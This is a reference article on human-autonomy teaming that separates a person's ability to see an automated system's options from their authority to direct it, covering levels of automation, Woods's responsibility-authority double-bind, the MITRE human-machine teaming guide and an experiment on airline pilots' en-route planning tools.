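# Directability and observability in human-autonomy teaming: seeing an autonomous system's options and having authority over them

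## Seeing a machine's options and having authority over them

Human-autonomy teaming is the study and design of work that people and autonomous machines do together, such as flying an airliner with the help of its computers or directing a group of drones. Researchers in the field distinguish the ability to see, understand and explore what the machine could do from the authority to guide, choose or reject what it does. A person often has both, but can have either without the other.

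A bus passenger with a map on her phone can see every road to the station and the traffic on each, but the bus will still take its usual road. A man driving alone with a basic satnav is free to ignore the route it displays, but it doesn't show him any others.

In engineering, a solution space is the set of courses of action that could meet a goal within the limits of the situation. Exploring it means generating, comparing and testing alternatives before anyone chooses one. A passenger in a car can explore the solution space but can't act on what she finds, while the driver can act without exploring it.

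### Supervisory control and the ten levels

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while the machine carries out the task. For example, an operator on a ship could use a joystick to steer every movement of a mechanical arm on an undersea vehicle. Under supervisory control, she instead records a series of commands once (grip the nut, turn it, pull, and turn again if it still resists), presses a button and watches. If the arm goes wrong, she can stop it or finish the job with the joystick. This was a practical compromise in the 1970s, because divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody could build a robot that would do unfamiliar jobs on the seabed by itself.

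*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control such vehicles. Researchers now cite the report mostly for its ten levels of automation, which range from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. The table paraphrases the levels, and its last two columns show who does what at each.

| Level | Arrangement | Who generates the options | Who selects one |
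|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it over for the computer to carry out | Person | Person |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | Computer helps | Person |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | Computer helps | Person |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | Computer | Computer, but the person may ignore it |
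| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Computer | Computer, with the person's approval |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | Computer | Computer, unless the person stops it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | Computer | Computer |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | Computer | Computer |
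| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all | Computer | Computer |

The scale combines who generates the options with who selects one, and from level 7 onwards it also covers how much the person learns afterwards. As the levels rise, the person loses first the choice and then the information. The bus passenger doesn't fit anywhere on the scale, because no level describes a machine that displays all its options for a person to inspect and then picks one without asking. The satnav driver fits at level 4. A driver whose satnav also displayed its reasons, its traffic data and four rejected routes would still be at level 4 if the satnav made the selection, even though he would be far better placed to disagree with it.

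Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later split up the scale by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can then automate most of the analysis and leave the selection to a person. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) goes further. He treats the level of automation and the level of human control as separate dimensions, and wants designers to aim high on both. On this view, more automation need not mean less authority. But this doesn't by itself separate authority from seeing the machine's options, since a person could have plenty of control and still not know what the options were.

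Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have long disagreed about whether such scales are useful. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, attacked the practice of dividing work by lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argued that automation changes the work itself and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it, so the more pressing question is how to make the person and the machine work well together. The scales' defenders include David Kaber and Mica Endsley, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes their side. They reply that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that researchers can use them to measure effects on workload and on people's grasp of the situation, that a level can change during the work, and that designers have to make these decisions anyway. One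 hope behind the scales was that a middle level would keep operators involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment that compared levels on a dynamic control task with that hope in mind. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, call the frameworks "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence" and doubt that the levels predict much.

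Most of this dispute is about prediction and design guidance. Its outcome hardly matters for the distinction between seeing a machine's options and choosing among them, because a single number can't represent both.

### Answering for a solution without much power over it

A scale of who does what also leaves out the position of the person who receives a machine's answer and has to bear the consequences. David Woods, then a researcher at Westinghouse, described that position in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985. He imagined a computer consultant of the sort that AI developers were under pressure to sell. The user starts a session, and the machine controls which data the user collects. The machine then outputs a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user acts on it or overrides it. Woods objected that this design uses the human as an interface between the machine and the world, gathering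 data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers.

The user remains responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine. Woods doubted that this authority is worth much in practice. If users can realistically only accept or reject the machine's advice, he saw a great danger that they would habitually do one or the other. They might reject everything, finding or inventing grounds for calling the machine unreliable, or accept everything, because the consequences of wrongly overriding it are too serious. He called this the responsibility-authority double-bind. Accepting everything leads to what researchers now call over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when the person's own knowledge should have led them to reject it. Woods contrasted this with referral to a human specialist, where people generally hand over responsibility and authority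 together.

Woods thought that checking each of the machine's answers was harder than it sounds. Very little research existed on how well people tell good machine solutions from bad ones, or on how much expertise they need to do it. The obvious check is to solve the problem oneself and compare, but then the user repeats the machine's work and can still only accept or reject its answer. A user who mostly approves answers also gets less of the practice needed to keep the skill, since people learn to diagnose faults by diagnosing them.

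His most telling example comes from a 1984 account of software for laying out integrated circuits. An experienced designer could let the program do all the work or do it all himself. If the program finished with five wires unconnected, the designer had to fix them without knowing why it had placed anything where it had or why it had failed on those wires, so he had to rethink the whole problem from the beginning. He had the authority to change or discard the layout, but he couldn't make a small correction without some idea of what the rest of the design was for. When users can't see any of a machine's reasoning, they are left with only full automation or full takeover.

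The consultant is hypothetical, and Woods leaves readers to judge how closely the products of the day resembled it. But he cites earlier observations of the double-bind in decision aids without AI and in a 1976 study of an automated steel mill. These show that the problem existed, though not how common it was.

Woods based his alternative partly on studies of people advising people. In 1980 James Alty and Mike Coombs examined how computer users consulted human experts. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the whole exchange. He asked for some facts, then produced a solution with little explanation of how he had reached it, and it often solved something other than the user's real problem. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a good adviser should help the person explore the solution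 space by answering questions such as what would happen if the user did x, what side effects x has and how x and y interact. He accepted, however, that a fully automated decision system may be the right answer where the trouble is a dangerous environment.

### Observability and directability

Woods and Klaus Christoffersen named the missing qualities in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), and argued that designers must build both in from the beginning. Observability means that users can follow what a machine is doing and tell what it will do next, given how the process itself is going. Directability means that users can redirect the machine's activities fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. The circuit designer could intervene, but not fluently, because intervening meant starting again.

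Christoffersen and Woods argue that many joint systems of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that show little of what they are doing and are hard to direct. This reverses the traditional explanation of accidents, which attributes the failures of such systems to human error. If this is right, a good safety record is weak evidence that a machine is easy to observe or direct, since its operators may be compensating for the lack of both.

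Two years later, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out a longer list of requirements in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*. They start from teams of people, arguing that people who work together must agree to do so, be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. They use "directability" to mean the capacity to deliberately assess and modify the other parties' actions as conditions and priorities change.

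The ten challenges then apply this to machines. A machine agent should keep to the agreement to work together, model its partners' intentions, be predictable, be directable, reveal its status and intentions, interpret the signals of others, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help to manage attention and limit the effort that coordination takes. Human teammates must be *mutually* directable, but the fourth challenge requires only that agents be directable. To make agents directable, Klein and colleagues favour policies, explicit limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change while the agent is running, without rewriting its code.

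Klein and colleagues had evidence about observability from airliners. Research on flight management systems, the computers that handle an airliner's navigation and flight path, had found that pilots were often baffled about what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also describe a case in which ice on a wing makes the lift uneven. The automation compensates invisibly until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then take over too late or unprepared, and the aircraft lurches. The pilots had full authority to take control at any time, but no reason to use it until the situation was already bad. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which Klein and colleagues consider a poor one because in practice it tends to trigger too early or too late.

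Two of the five, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, later worked with other colleagues to reduce the list to something an engineer could use. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, match most of the ten challenges to three requirements:

- Observability means making the pertinent aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, observable to others. It includes the ability to observe and interpret the signals that others give.
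- Predictability means acting predictably enough that others can reasonably rely on one's actions when they consider their own.
- Directability means being able to direct the behaviour of others and, in turn, being open to direction by them.

The reasoning behind the approach is that delegating a task creates a new need to direct whoever does it. They illustrate this with a blind person and a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but once it is leading, the person needs a way to control where it leads.

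Johnson and colleagues also find the three requirements in a field study, published by Kristen Stubbs and colleagues in 2007, of scientists working remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot execute their commands, so they lacked the context to clear up problems. They also didn't understand why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some actions that only the robot could perform. Stubbs and her colleagues didn't use the three terms, so the match is Johnson and colleagues' interpretation, though it seems fair. Johnson and colleagues don't think more of each quality is always better. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so they advise designers to provide enough for the work and no more.

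Their definition of directability is much wider than formal authority. It covers explicit commands, such as assigning tasks and roles, but also guidance, suggestions and any warning that the speaker expects to change what somebody does. A bus passenger who shouts that the road ahead has flooded is therefore directing the driver, although she has no authority over the bus. Machines can direct people too, so a satnav that displays a speed-camera warning is directing the motorist. This broad definition suits a theory of teamwork, but it is less helpful for working out who can decide what, because a machine could score well on directability while its user only made suggestions. For that purpose, it is better to define directability as how far a person can steer the machine. Authority is then the recognised power to decide which solution the machine or its crew carries out, which is distinct from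 being accountable for the result.

Researchers still use these terms. Johnson and colleagues used the triad to build a robot system for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition. The MITRE guide to human-machine teaming includes directability and exploring the solution space as two of its ten themes. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from the aviation project SafeTeam, lists the three terms under the abbreviation OPD. Experimenters more often study observability as "transparency", meaning the information a machine gives about its actions, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. In the December 2025 talk *When AI agents misbehave*, Woods (2025) was still asking how to design AI agents as collaborative players when disruptions arise.

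### What a person can do to a machine's solution

"Directable" can mean very different things in practice. Suppose a car plans its own route and drives it. From weakest to strongest, the powers its passenger might have are these:

1. Stop or refuse. The passenger can cancel the trip or turn down the route, with no say in what replaces it.
2. Choose from a list. The car displays three routes and the passenger picks one. The software still determines which three.
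3. Shape the search with constraints or weights. A constraint is a limit that any solution must respect, such as "no toll roads". A weight is a number that says how much one criterion counts when the machine scores its options, so the passenger might make cost count twice as much as time.
4. Substitute another solution. The passenger draws a route of her own and the car drives it.
5. Take over. The passenger takes the wheel.

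This reference's own ordering ranks the powers by how much the person determines the outcome. Other rankings would be reasonable, since a stop button may be worth more in an emergency than everything else on the list. Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers some of these powers. Choosing from a list is level 2 or 3, and refusing is somewhere between 4 and 6. No level clearly covers a passenger who rules out toll roads before the software searches for a route.

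Each power also requires different knowledge. A person can refuse a route knowing only that something about it is wrong, though, as Woods's double-bind illustrates, people may use a bare veto badly. To choose from a list, they need some understanding of how the options differ. To set weights, they need some idea of how the machine scores its options, or the results will surprise them. To substitute a route, the passenger needs to know the roads, and it helps a great deal if the software can check her route for closures before the car sets off.

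Taking over requires the most from a person, and the ranking can mislead here. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with as few actions as possible, but after a long period of only monitoring, the same operator may handle it like a novice and make it oscillate around its target. He will then also struggle to tell whether the readings result from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged correction. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) sets a general requirement that capability, authority, control and responsibility be consistent with one another. Bainbridge's operator has the authority, control and responsibility, but has lost some of the capability because his job was to monitor.

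## The MITRE guide to human-machine teaming

Developers can't build observability or directability into software until someone turns them into specific requirements. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) tried to do this in the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, for machines ranging from autonomous vehicles to digital assistants. The guide comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, and one of its six authors worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. McDermott and colleagues had noticed that researchers published plenty of advice on human-machine teamwork, but developers rarely used it to design operational systems.

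The guide lists exploring a machine's options and directing the machine as separate themes, each with its own requirements. This separation works well for many of the requirements, but it doesn't work for a few.

### From research papers to requirements

McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, describe how they compiled the requirements. They started with 76 papers on subjects such as trust in automation, human-robot teams and how cockpit automation surprises pilots. They picked out the papers most likely to contain usable guidance, summarised 39 of them and found ten common themes. They then sorted the guidance by theme and rewrote it in the language of engineering specifications, which state what a system "shall" do.

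The guide's requirements are deliberately more general than ordinary engineering requirements, each of which is a single testable statement. Some combine several ideas, and some of the advice conflicts, for example on whether the person or the machine should have final authority. McDermott and colleagues accept this because they don't expect any single system to meet every requirement.

A project team therefore has to choose the relevant requirements and make them specific. One general requirement is that people can give the software information its algorithms left out. In the 2017 paper, this becomes a requirement that a logistician or commander using a tool that calculates fuel use for a plan can enter the troops' speed, given the likely casualties and the weight of supplies. To find such details, the team interviews at least three to five experienced people in each role, usually for 90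 minutes, and sorts their answers by theme.

| Theme | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the machine is doing, and the information and calculations behind its advice |
| Predictability | People can tell what the machine intends to do and where the situation is heading |
| Directing attention | The machine alerts people to critical changes and obstacles |
| Exploring the solution space | People and machines generate and compare solutions, and widen or narrow the search |
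| Adaptability | People and machines can recognise and handle unexpected situations |
| Directability | People can redirect the machine's resources, activities and priorities, stop it or take over |
| Calibrated trust | People know when to rely on the machine and when to check it |
| Common ground | People and machines keep up a shared picture of goals, assumptions and intentions |
| Information presentation | Displays are simple and easy to understand |
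| Design process | Designers study the users' work and test their ideas with them |

### Three of the themes compared

An autonomous telescope in the guide illustrates the difference between observability and directability. The telescope begins to close its dome and notifies the operator that the wind is high and likely to stay high. She now knows what it is doing and why, but the notification doesn't give her a way to keep the dome open. Under Directability, McDermott and colleagues separately require that the operator be able to redirect the telescope if it starts to close the dome.

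Under the Observability requirements, a machine provides continuing feedback on its reliability, explains its errors and reports how well it has performed in particular conditions. It also displays its goals, progress, difficulties, intermediate results and projections, including how uncertain those projections are. In one example, the operators of a planning system can open a calculation to see how much weight each factor carries. But all of this information could be about a single solution, so a planner might understand why the software recommends the coast road without knowing that the mountain road would take only ten minutes longer.

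The requirements for Exploring the Solution Space address this problem. The software should produce solutions quickly, so that people have time to try several, and the solutions should be "operationally distinct". Five routes that all follow the coast road and differ only in where the trucks refuel would give the planner little choice. People should also be able to devise solutions without the software, compare solutions quickly and run "what if" tests. The software can offer a first analysis as a starting point, suggest other possibilities as people work and point out alternatives to a nearly finished plan.

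Most of the 18 Directability requirements concern authority over what the machine does. People can change its priorities, redirect its resources and tasks, stop it, override it, and take partial or full manual control. They can also exceed the system's normal operating limits if they judge it necessary, switch the automation on or off, and move between levels of automation.

The Directability and Exploring themes overlap in a group of Directability requirements headed "Specifying Constraints for Collaborative Problem Solving". Under these requirements, people can revise the problem, change default assumptions, enter detailed constraints and perform "what if" analysis. Constraints and "what if" tests also appear under Exploring, as does adding information that the algorithms lack, which is one of the reasons in the Directability requirements for redirecting a machine. McDermott and colleagues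 acknowledge that many of the themes are closely related and discuss several pairs, but not this one.

The guide's examples of constraints fall under three themes. Locking part of a plan is under Exploring, and setting constraints for one plan or a whole mission is under Adaptability. Under Directability, someone planning a surveillance mission marks the regions where stealth is critical and sets the relative importance of persistent surveillance in different regions. The stealth regions are constraints and the relative importance is a weight, so this example includes both ways of shaping a machine's search.

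The same difficulty arises when sorting real interviews. One Army interviewee wanted to use the intelligence officer's knowledge to override the software's analysis. The officer might know, for example, that a dry creek bed becomes impassable after three days of rain. The guide presents this as an example of Directability, but it would fit equally well under Exploring, because the officer is supplying a fact that the software didn't have.

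### Plan locking: one control that does both

In the guide's one-sentence example of plan locking, the operator specifies the parts of a plan that she doesn't want to change, or that practically can't change, such as the location of particular equipment or forces.

Suppose a planner has to choose one of three sites for a fuel depot and one of two roads for a convoy. The software calculates how many hours each of the six plans would take.

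| Depot site | North road | South road |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 8 | 9 |
| River | 9 | 7 |
| Town | 5 | 6 |

With nothing locked, the software recommends the town depot and the north road, which takes five hours. But the planner knows that the river already has a depot that would be difficult to move, so she locks the depot there. That rules out four of the six plans, and the software now recommends the south road, which takes seven hours.

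The planner has directed the software, which can no longer pick a plan that moves the depot. She has also explored the solution space, because she has learned that leaving the depot where it is adds two hours and that the best road depends on the depot's location. If two hours matter a lot, she might ask whether the depot could move after all.

How much authority the lock gives her depends on how the result is used. If she is working on a draft and a commander will choose the plan, her lock is only a "what if" test, which the commander can ignore. If the software sends orders to the convoy as soon as it finishes calculating, the same lock is a command. She could also have authority without being able to explore the options. If the software had only ever displayed the south road and its seven hours, she would have fixed the depot's location without learning what she gave up by doing so.

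The theme a control like this belongs to matters less than what the person learns by using it and whether it binds whoever carries out the plan.

### The research behind the requirements

The guide identifies the source publications for almost every requirement by number. Number 27 is *Designing Collaborative Planning Systems*, a 2017 book chapter by Roth, Depass and colleagues. The guide cites it for seven of the nine Exploring requirements, including those on rapid solutions, distinct solutions, constraints, comparison and "what if" tests. It also cites the chapter for three Directability requirements, on changing priorities, revising the problem and entering constraints.

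Roth and colleagues draw on their experience developing the Rapid Course of Action Analysis Tool for transportation planners. The tool's simulation model needed detailed input, but planners were unlikely to have the details when a problem first reached them. The developers therefore built utilities that convert rough descriptions into detailed ones. A planner who knows only the total weight of the cargo can enter that and begin. One of the guide's Adaptability requirements, that people can specify a problem at different levels of abstraction, follows closely from this work.

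The "what if" requirements come from the same group of researchers. The guide cites Roth's chapter and a 2012 paper led by Robert Truxler under Exploring, and a 2015 paper led by Ronald Scott under Directability. Truxler and Scott both co-wrote the chapter. Most of the requirements on stopping and overriding a machine come instead from Charles Billings's 1997 work on aviation automation and a 2014 paper by Joe and colleagues on human-automation teamwork.

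This probably explains why the two themes overlap where they do. People who use planning software direct it mainly by changing the problem and running it again. The plan has no effect until somebody acts on it, so exploring and directing are almost the same activity. A pilot whose aircraft is already turning the wrong way has to direct it first and can consider the alternatives later. Because the evidence for the Exploring requirements comes largely from planning work, those requirements may not transfer well to machines that leave people only seconds to respond.

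### The questionnaire that leaves out directability

The guide also includes a questionnaire for evaluating an existing system (Appendix B). For each theme, the respondent rates the system high, medium or low, then describes what it does well and what it should do better. Eight themes have these questions: Observability, Predictability, Directing Attention, Exploring the Solution Space, Adaptability, Calibrated Trust, Common Ground and Information Presentation. Directability does not, although it is one of the nine capabilities from which respondents choose the three most relevant to the system at the end of the questionnaire.

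This is most likely an editing mistake. MITRE piloted the evaluation in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a military research prototype for controlling groups of uncrewed vehicles, and the guide's sample of the results includes an entry for Directability. A team that uses the printed form will learn how well a system suggests alternatives but may not learn whether people can redirect it. The form is easy to fix because the same three questions work for Directability.

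The pilot results also include a case where users had some directability but too little observability. They could quickly pause or cancel the vehicles' group tasks, and they could set soft constraints, which are preferences that the software tries to satisfy. But when the software couldn't satisfy a constraint, they couldn't see why, so they would have had to guess which one to relax. In the same pilot, written answers became shorter and poorer as the questionnaire went on, so McDermott and colleagues recommend asking the questions in an interview.

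### Interviews about a space-sensor scheduler

Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, used the guide's interview method on MACHINA, a prototype that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US Space Force. The telescopes track satellites and other objects in orbit, but there are too few to watch everything. An operator gives MACHINA an objective, such as keeping track of a particular object, with a start time, end time and priority. The software breaks this into requests for individual telescopes, and a scheduler fits the requests together.

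The researchers interviewed seven or eight people (the paper's text and its table of participants give different numbers), including testers of the system, members of a squadron that expected to use it and an operator of an existing telescope network. They drew 22 "cognitive requirements" from the interviews, which were things that the people and the software would have to manage between them, and published an example for each group of themes.

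One interviewee wanted a preview button to display a tentative schedule and play it forward, because observations often failed for reasons that weren't obvious to users. Others wanted to know the rationale for a schedule, the software's confidence in it, and its risks.

Other requests were about authority. One interviewee didn't want MACHINA to generate priorities: "I want to articulate to the automation what is important." Another wanted people to keep final approval so that they could adjust a schedule before it ran. This interviewee said people may have information about political events or a change in the commander's intentions that the software lacks.

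An operator who had the preview without final approval could see that a schedule was going to miss an important satellite but couldn't prevent it, while final approval without the preview would put her close to Woods's double-bind. In a group session, four squadron members sketched a display that would help with both, with a timeline for scrolling back through successful and missed observations and forward through planned ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that operators need to "visualize and manipulate" the schedule.

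The interviews are decent evidence that operators want both to see a system's options and to have authority over them, and that they can describe the two separately. They are weaker evidence that the guide's categories are the right ones, because the questions followed its themes. The interview plan paired Exploring with Predictability, and Directability with Adaptability, which partly sorted the answers in advance. MACHINA was still in beta testing, and the study didn't measure whether a preview or an approval step improves anyone's decisions.

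### Later uses and revisions

The guide compiles requirements that nobody has validated as a set. McDermott and colleagues call them evidence-based, and many of them rest on respectable research, but support for individual requirements doesn't establish that a machine built to the whole list will work better with people. None of the later work described below compares a machine built to the list with one built without it.

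Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020), two of whom co-wrote the guide, applied its ideas to military planning in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, which presents an engineering process for making AI a partner to decision-makers. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) built eight of the guide's ten themes into a design for drones that assist emergency services. They started from a standard loop for self-adjusting software, in which the machine monitors its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a response and carries it out.

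Cleland-Huang and colleagues separate exploring from directing and place them differently in the loop. People explore through interactive views and simulations during analysis and planning. They also direct the machine during these stages by intervening in its plans, and they continue to direct it while it acts, when a drone with low confidence requests help. This division is sensible, although the two still overlap in planning. The paper illustrates the design with worked examples but doesn't test whether it improves teamwork.

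Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer similar guidance in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They reviewed 120 articles and revised their heuristics after two rounds of feedback from practitioners, eight in the first and thirteen in the second. One of the fourteen resulting heuristics is that machines should defer to people. This means that users must be able to take full control and that the machine's outputs shouldn't unduly sway their judgement. Another is that people need enough time to intervene, since otherwise they will be responsible for actions they can't control.

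Work by Jalaeian and colleagues also raises a problem for the guide's advice on exploring. They warn that recommendations change how people solve problems, for better and for worse, and they class even filtering information as moderately assertive. The guide recommends that the software offer a first analysis to start people thinking. If that analysis is wrong but persuasive, people may explore less than they would have without it. Jalaeian and colleagues say their own heuristics still need empirical evaluation.

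In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including the guide. They considered using the guide's themes as a starting framework but chose a NASA standard instead, because the guide's categories are broad and its requirements intentionally generic. They do suggest using the guide's interview questions alongside their taxonomy.

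Mavridou and colleagues separate giving people information, supporting their decisions and letting them control the robot, but they put some of the guide's requirements in unexpected categories. They place overriding the automation under safety rather than control. The guide lists letting users enter informal priorities under Adaptability, but Mavridou and colleagues count it as sharing information because it informs the robot about the person.

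To test the scheme, Mavridou and colleagues interviewed five experts and tried to classify 448 further requirements from 19 other sources, of which 412 fitted an existing subcategory. This is good evidence that the scheme covers what engineers write down, but it doesn't show whether robots that meet the requirements make better teammates. Only four of the 448 concerned overriding a robot or shutting it down, compared with 64 on interface design. Mavridou and colleagues regard the low number as a real gap in how people specify these systems. Part of the difference may be that a stop button can be required in one sentence, while a display needs dozens.

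## Route planning for airliners

The MITRE guide recommends that planning software offer people a first analysis, while Jalaeian and colleagues warn that such advice changes how people solve the problem. An experiment with airline pilots in the early 1990s partly supports both. Every pilot could choose any route, so they all had the same authority, and only the help they got from the computer differed.

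An airliner rarely follows its original flight plan exactly. Storms move, airports close and passengers fall ill, so someone has to plan a new route during the flight. There are many possible routes because an aircraft can fly through many combinations of navigational fixes, the named points that aircraft fly between, at many altitudes. The planner has to balance safety, fuel, time and comfort using a weather forecast that may be wrong.

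### Three versions of one planning tool

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tried out three versions of a planning tool on thirty airline pilots, ten per version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. All three versions displayed a map, the current weather, a forecast for one hour ahead, and the fuel use and arrival time of up to four routes. They differed in how much of the search the computer did:

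- Sketching only. The pilot draws a route by clicking on one fix after another, and the computer works out the fuel, the timing and the best altitudes.
- Sketching and constraints. The pilot can also set a destination and the most turbulence and rain he will accept, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- Automatic suggestion. The pilot has both of these tools, and the computer also displays a route of its own as soon as it detects a problem with the original one. By default, this route avoids all predicted turbulence and rain.

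The third group therefore had every tool the other two had. Each pilot spent about half the three-hour session learning his version, then worked through the same four storms in the same order, thinking aloud. Pilots in the third group were told they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

The table gives the number of pilots out of ten. "Explored" means a pilot examined specific routes in more than one general direction, such as north and south of the storm.

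| Case | What the pilots did | Sketching only | With constraints | With automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Explored more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Chose a northern route, which saved fuel | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | Explored more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
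| 3 | Explored more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | Chose a northern route, closer to the storm's path | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Explored more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Drawing a route and judging a finished one

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storms reached 37,000 feet, the aircraft could not climb above 33,000, and the only gap in the line was forecast to close. All thirty pilots chose to go north. But only two of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose the route that the computer recommended to the other groups, and six chose one that stayed farther from the storm.

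Layton and colleagues trace the difference to a single fix, where a pilot could continue along the north of the storm or take a shorter route by starting to turn south towards Northbrook. The sketchers had to draw this leg themselves, so they zoomed in, saw that the shorter leg passed close to the edge of the forecast storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the twenty pilots in the other groups looked at the whole route on the national map, often without displaying the airways. At that scale the route clearly avoided the storm and saved fuel, and they accepted it without looking closely at the turn.

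None of these routes was bad, so Case 1 shows a difference in how the pilots thought, not a mistake. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference. They knew in general that a suggestion might stop people from thinking about uncertainty, but they hadn't noticed that the problem applied to this storm. They write that they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots who received suggestions.

Drawing a route by hand also had drawbacks. Two of the sketchers in Case 1 turned off the original route too late, which wasted fuel. In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, also near Chicago, met a storm that looked smaller on its southern side, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map.

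The sketchers explored more than anyone else in this case. Eight of them examined both directions, so at least two of the four who went south must have looked at a northern route first. Exploring options only helps if people compare them on the things that matter, and here a program that did the searching was better at finding the efficient route.

### A poor suggestion from the computer

The researchers designed Case 3 to make the computer fail. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and storms covered a wide area, some reaching 43,000 feet. The computer's search treated the forecast as certain. With its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, the computer recommended an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown and merged. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the computer recommended a safer western route.

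One sketcher, three pilots with constraints and four with the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. This is accurate, but it compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least this large between two groups of ten would still appear about 30% of the time.

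The order of the cases is another difficulty. Before the third group reached Case 3, the computer had given them a reasonable route and then an excellent one. They may have accepted the third suggestion partly because the first two were good, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the design. But the researchers predicted the result, and the pilots' comments show fairly clearly how it came about.

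The pilots who accepted the poor route hadn't simply obeyed the computer. Nine of the ten in the automatic group explored more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, though this may have taken them less effort because they began with one alternative on the screen. Several of them worked out a western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. Seeing no other options, they went back to the eastern route, and they never considered that the forecast for the storms on either side of it might be wrong. One later told the researchers that he would have preferred to go west.

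The sketcher who chose the eastern route did so on his own. At each fix he asked only which leg to fly next, and he chose one early leg because it kept him farther from a storm. He never compared the entire eastern and western routes, and he too said afterwards that the western one was clearly better. Another sketcher went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Drawing one leg at a time had made pilots more careful in Case 1, but in Case 3 it kept at least one of them from considering the route as a whole.

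### A case with no right answer

Case 4 was simpler. A single storm near Dallas, moving slowly northeast, lay in the path of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The northern route was shorter, but taking it would break the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer.

Of the pilots who sketched their own routes, five went north, four went south and one kept to the original route at a higher altitude. The pilots with constraints split the same way. Of those with the automatic suggestion, seven went north, two went south and one kept to the original route at a higher altitude. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. The disagreement within each group matters more, since a third of these experienced pilots thought the southern route was worth the extra distance and most of the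 rest didn't.

Layton and colleagues conclude that people need tools for building their own alternatives even when the computer recommends some. This is a good argument for directability that doesn't depend on the computer making mistakes. The computer's northern route was reasonable, but a captain who wanted a wider margin had a legitimate reason to reject it.

### Over-reliance and the timing of advice

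Layton and colleagues think "over-reliant" is too shallow an explanation for the pilots' behavior in Case 3, although it seems to fit the pilot who preferred the western route but chose the computer's eastern one. The label describes the outcome but doesn't help a designer decide what to change. It also implies that the pilots accepted the advice blindly, when most of them had compared it with something else. Layton and colleagues' explanation is that each design led pilots to look at particular displays at particular moments, which determined which doubts occurred to them.

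That explanation fits the pilots' comments in Case 1 well, but the researchers didn't test a tool that displayed a finished route and then made pilots zoom in on each turn. If pilots using that tool had become as cautious as the sketchers, it would be clear that the close view mattered, rather than the effort of drawing.

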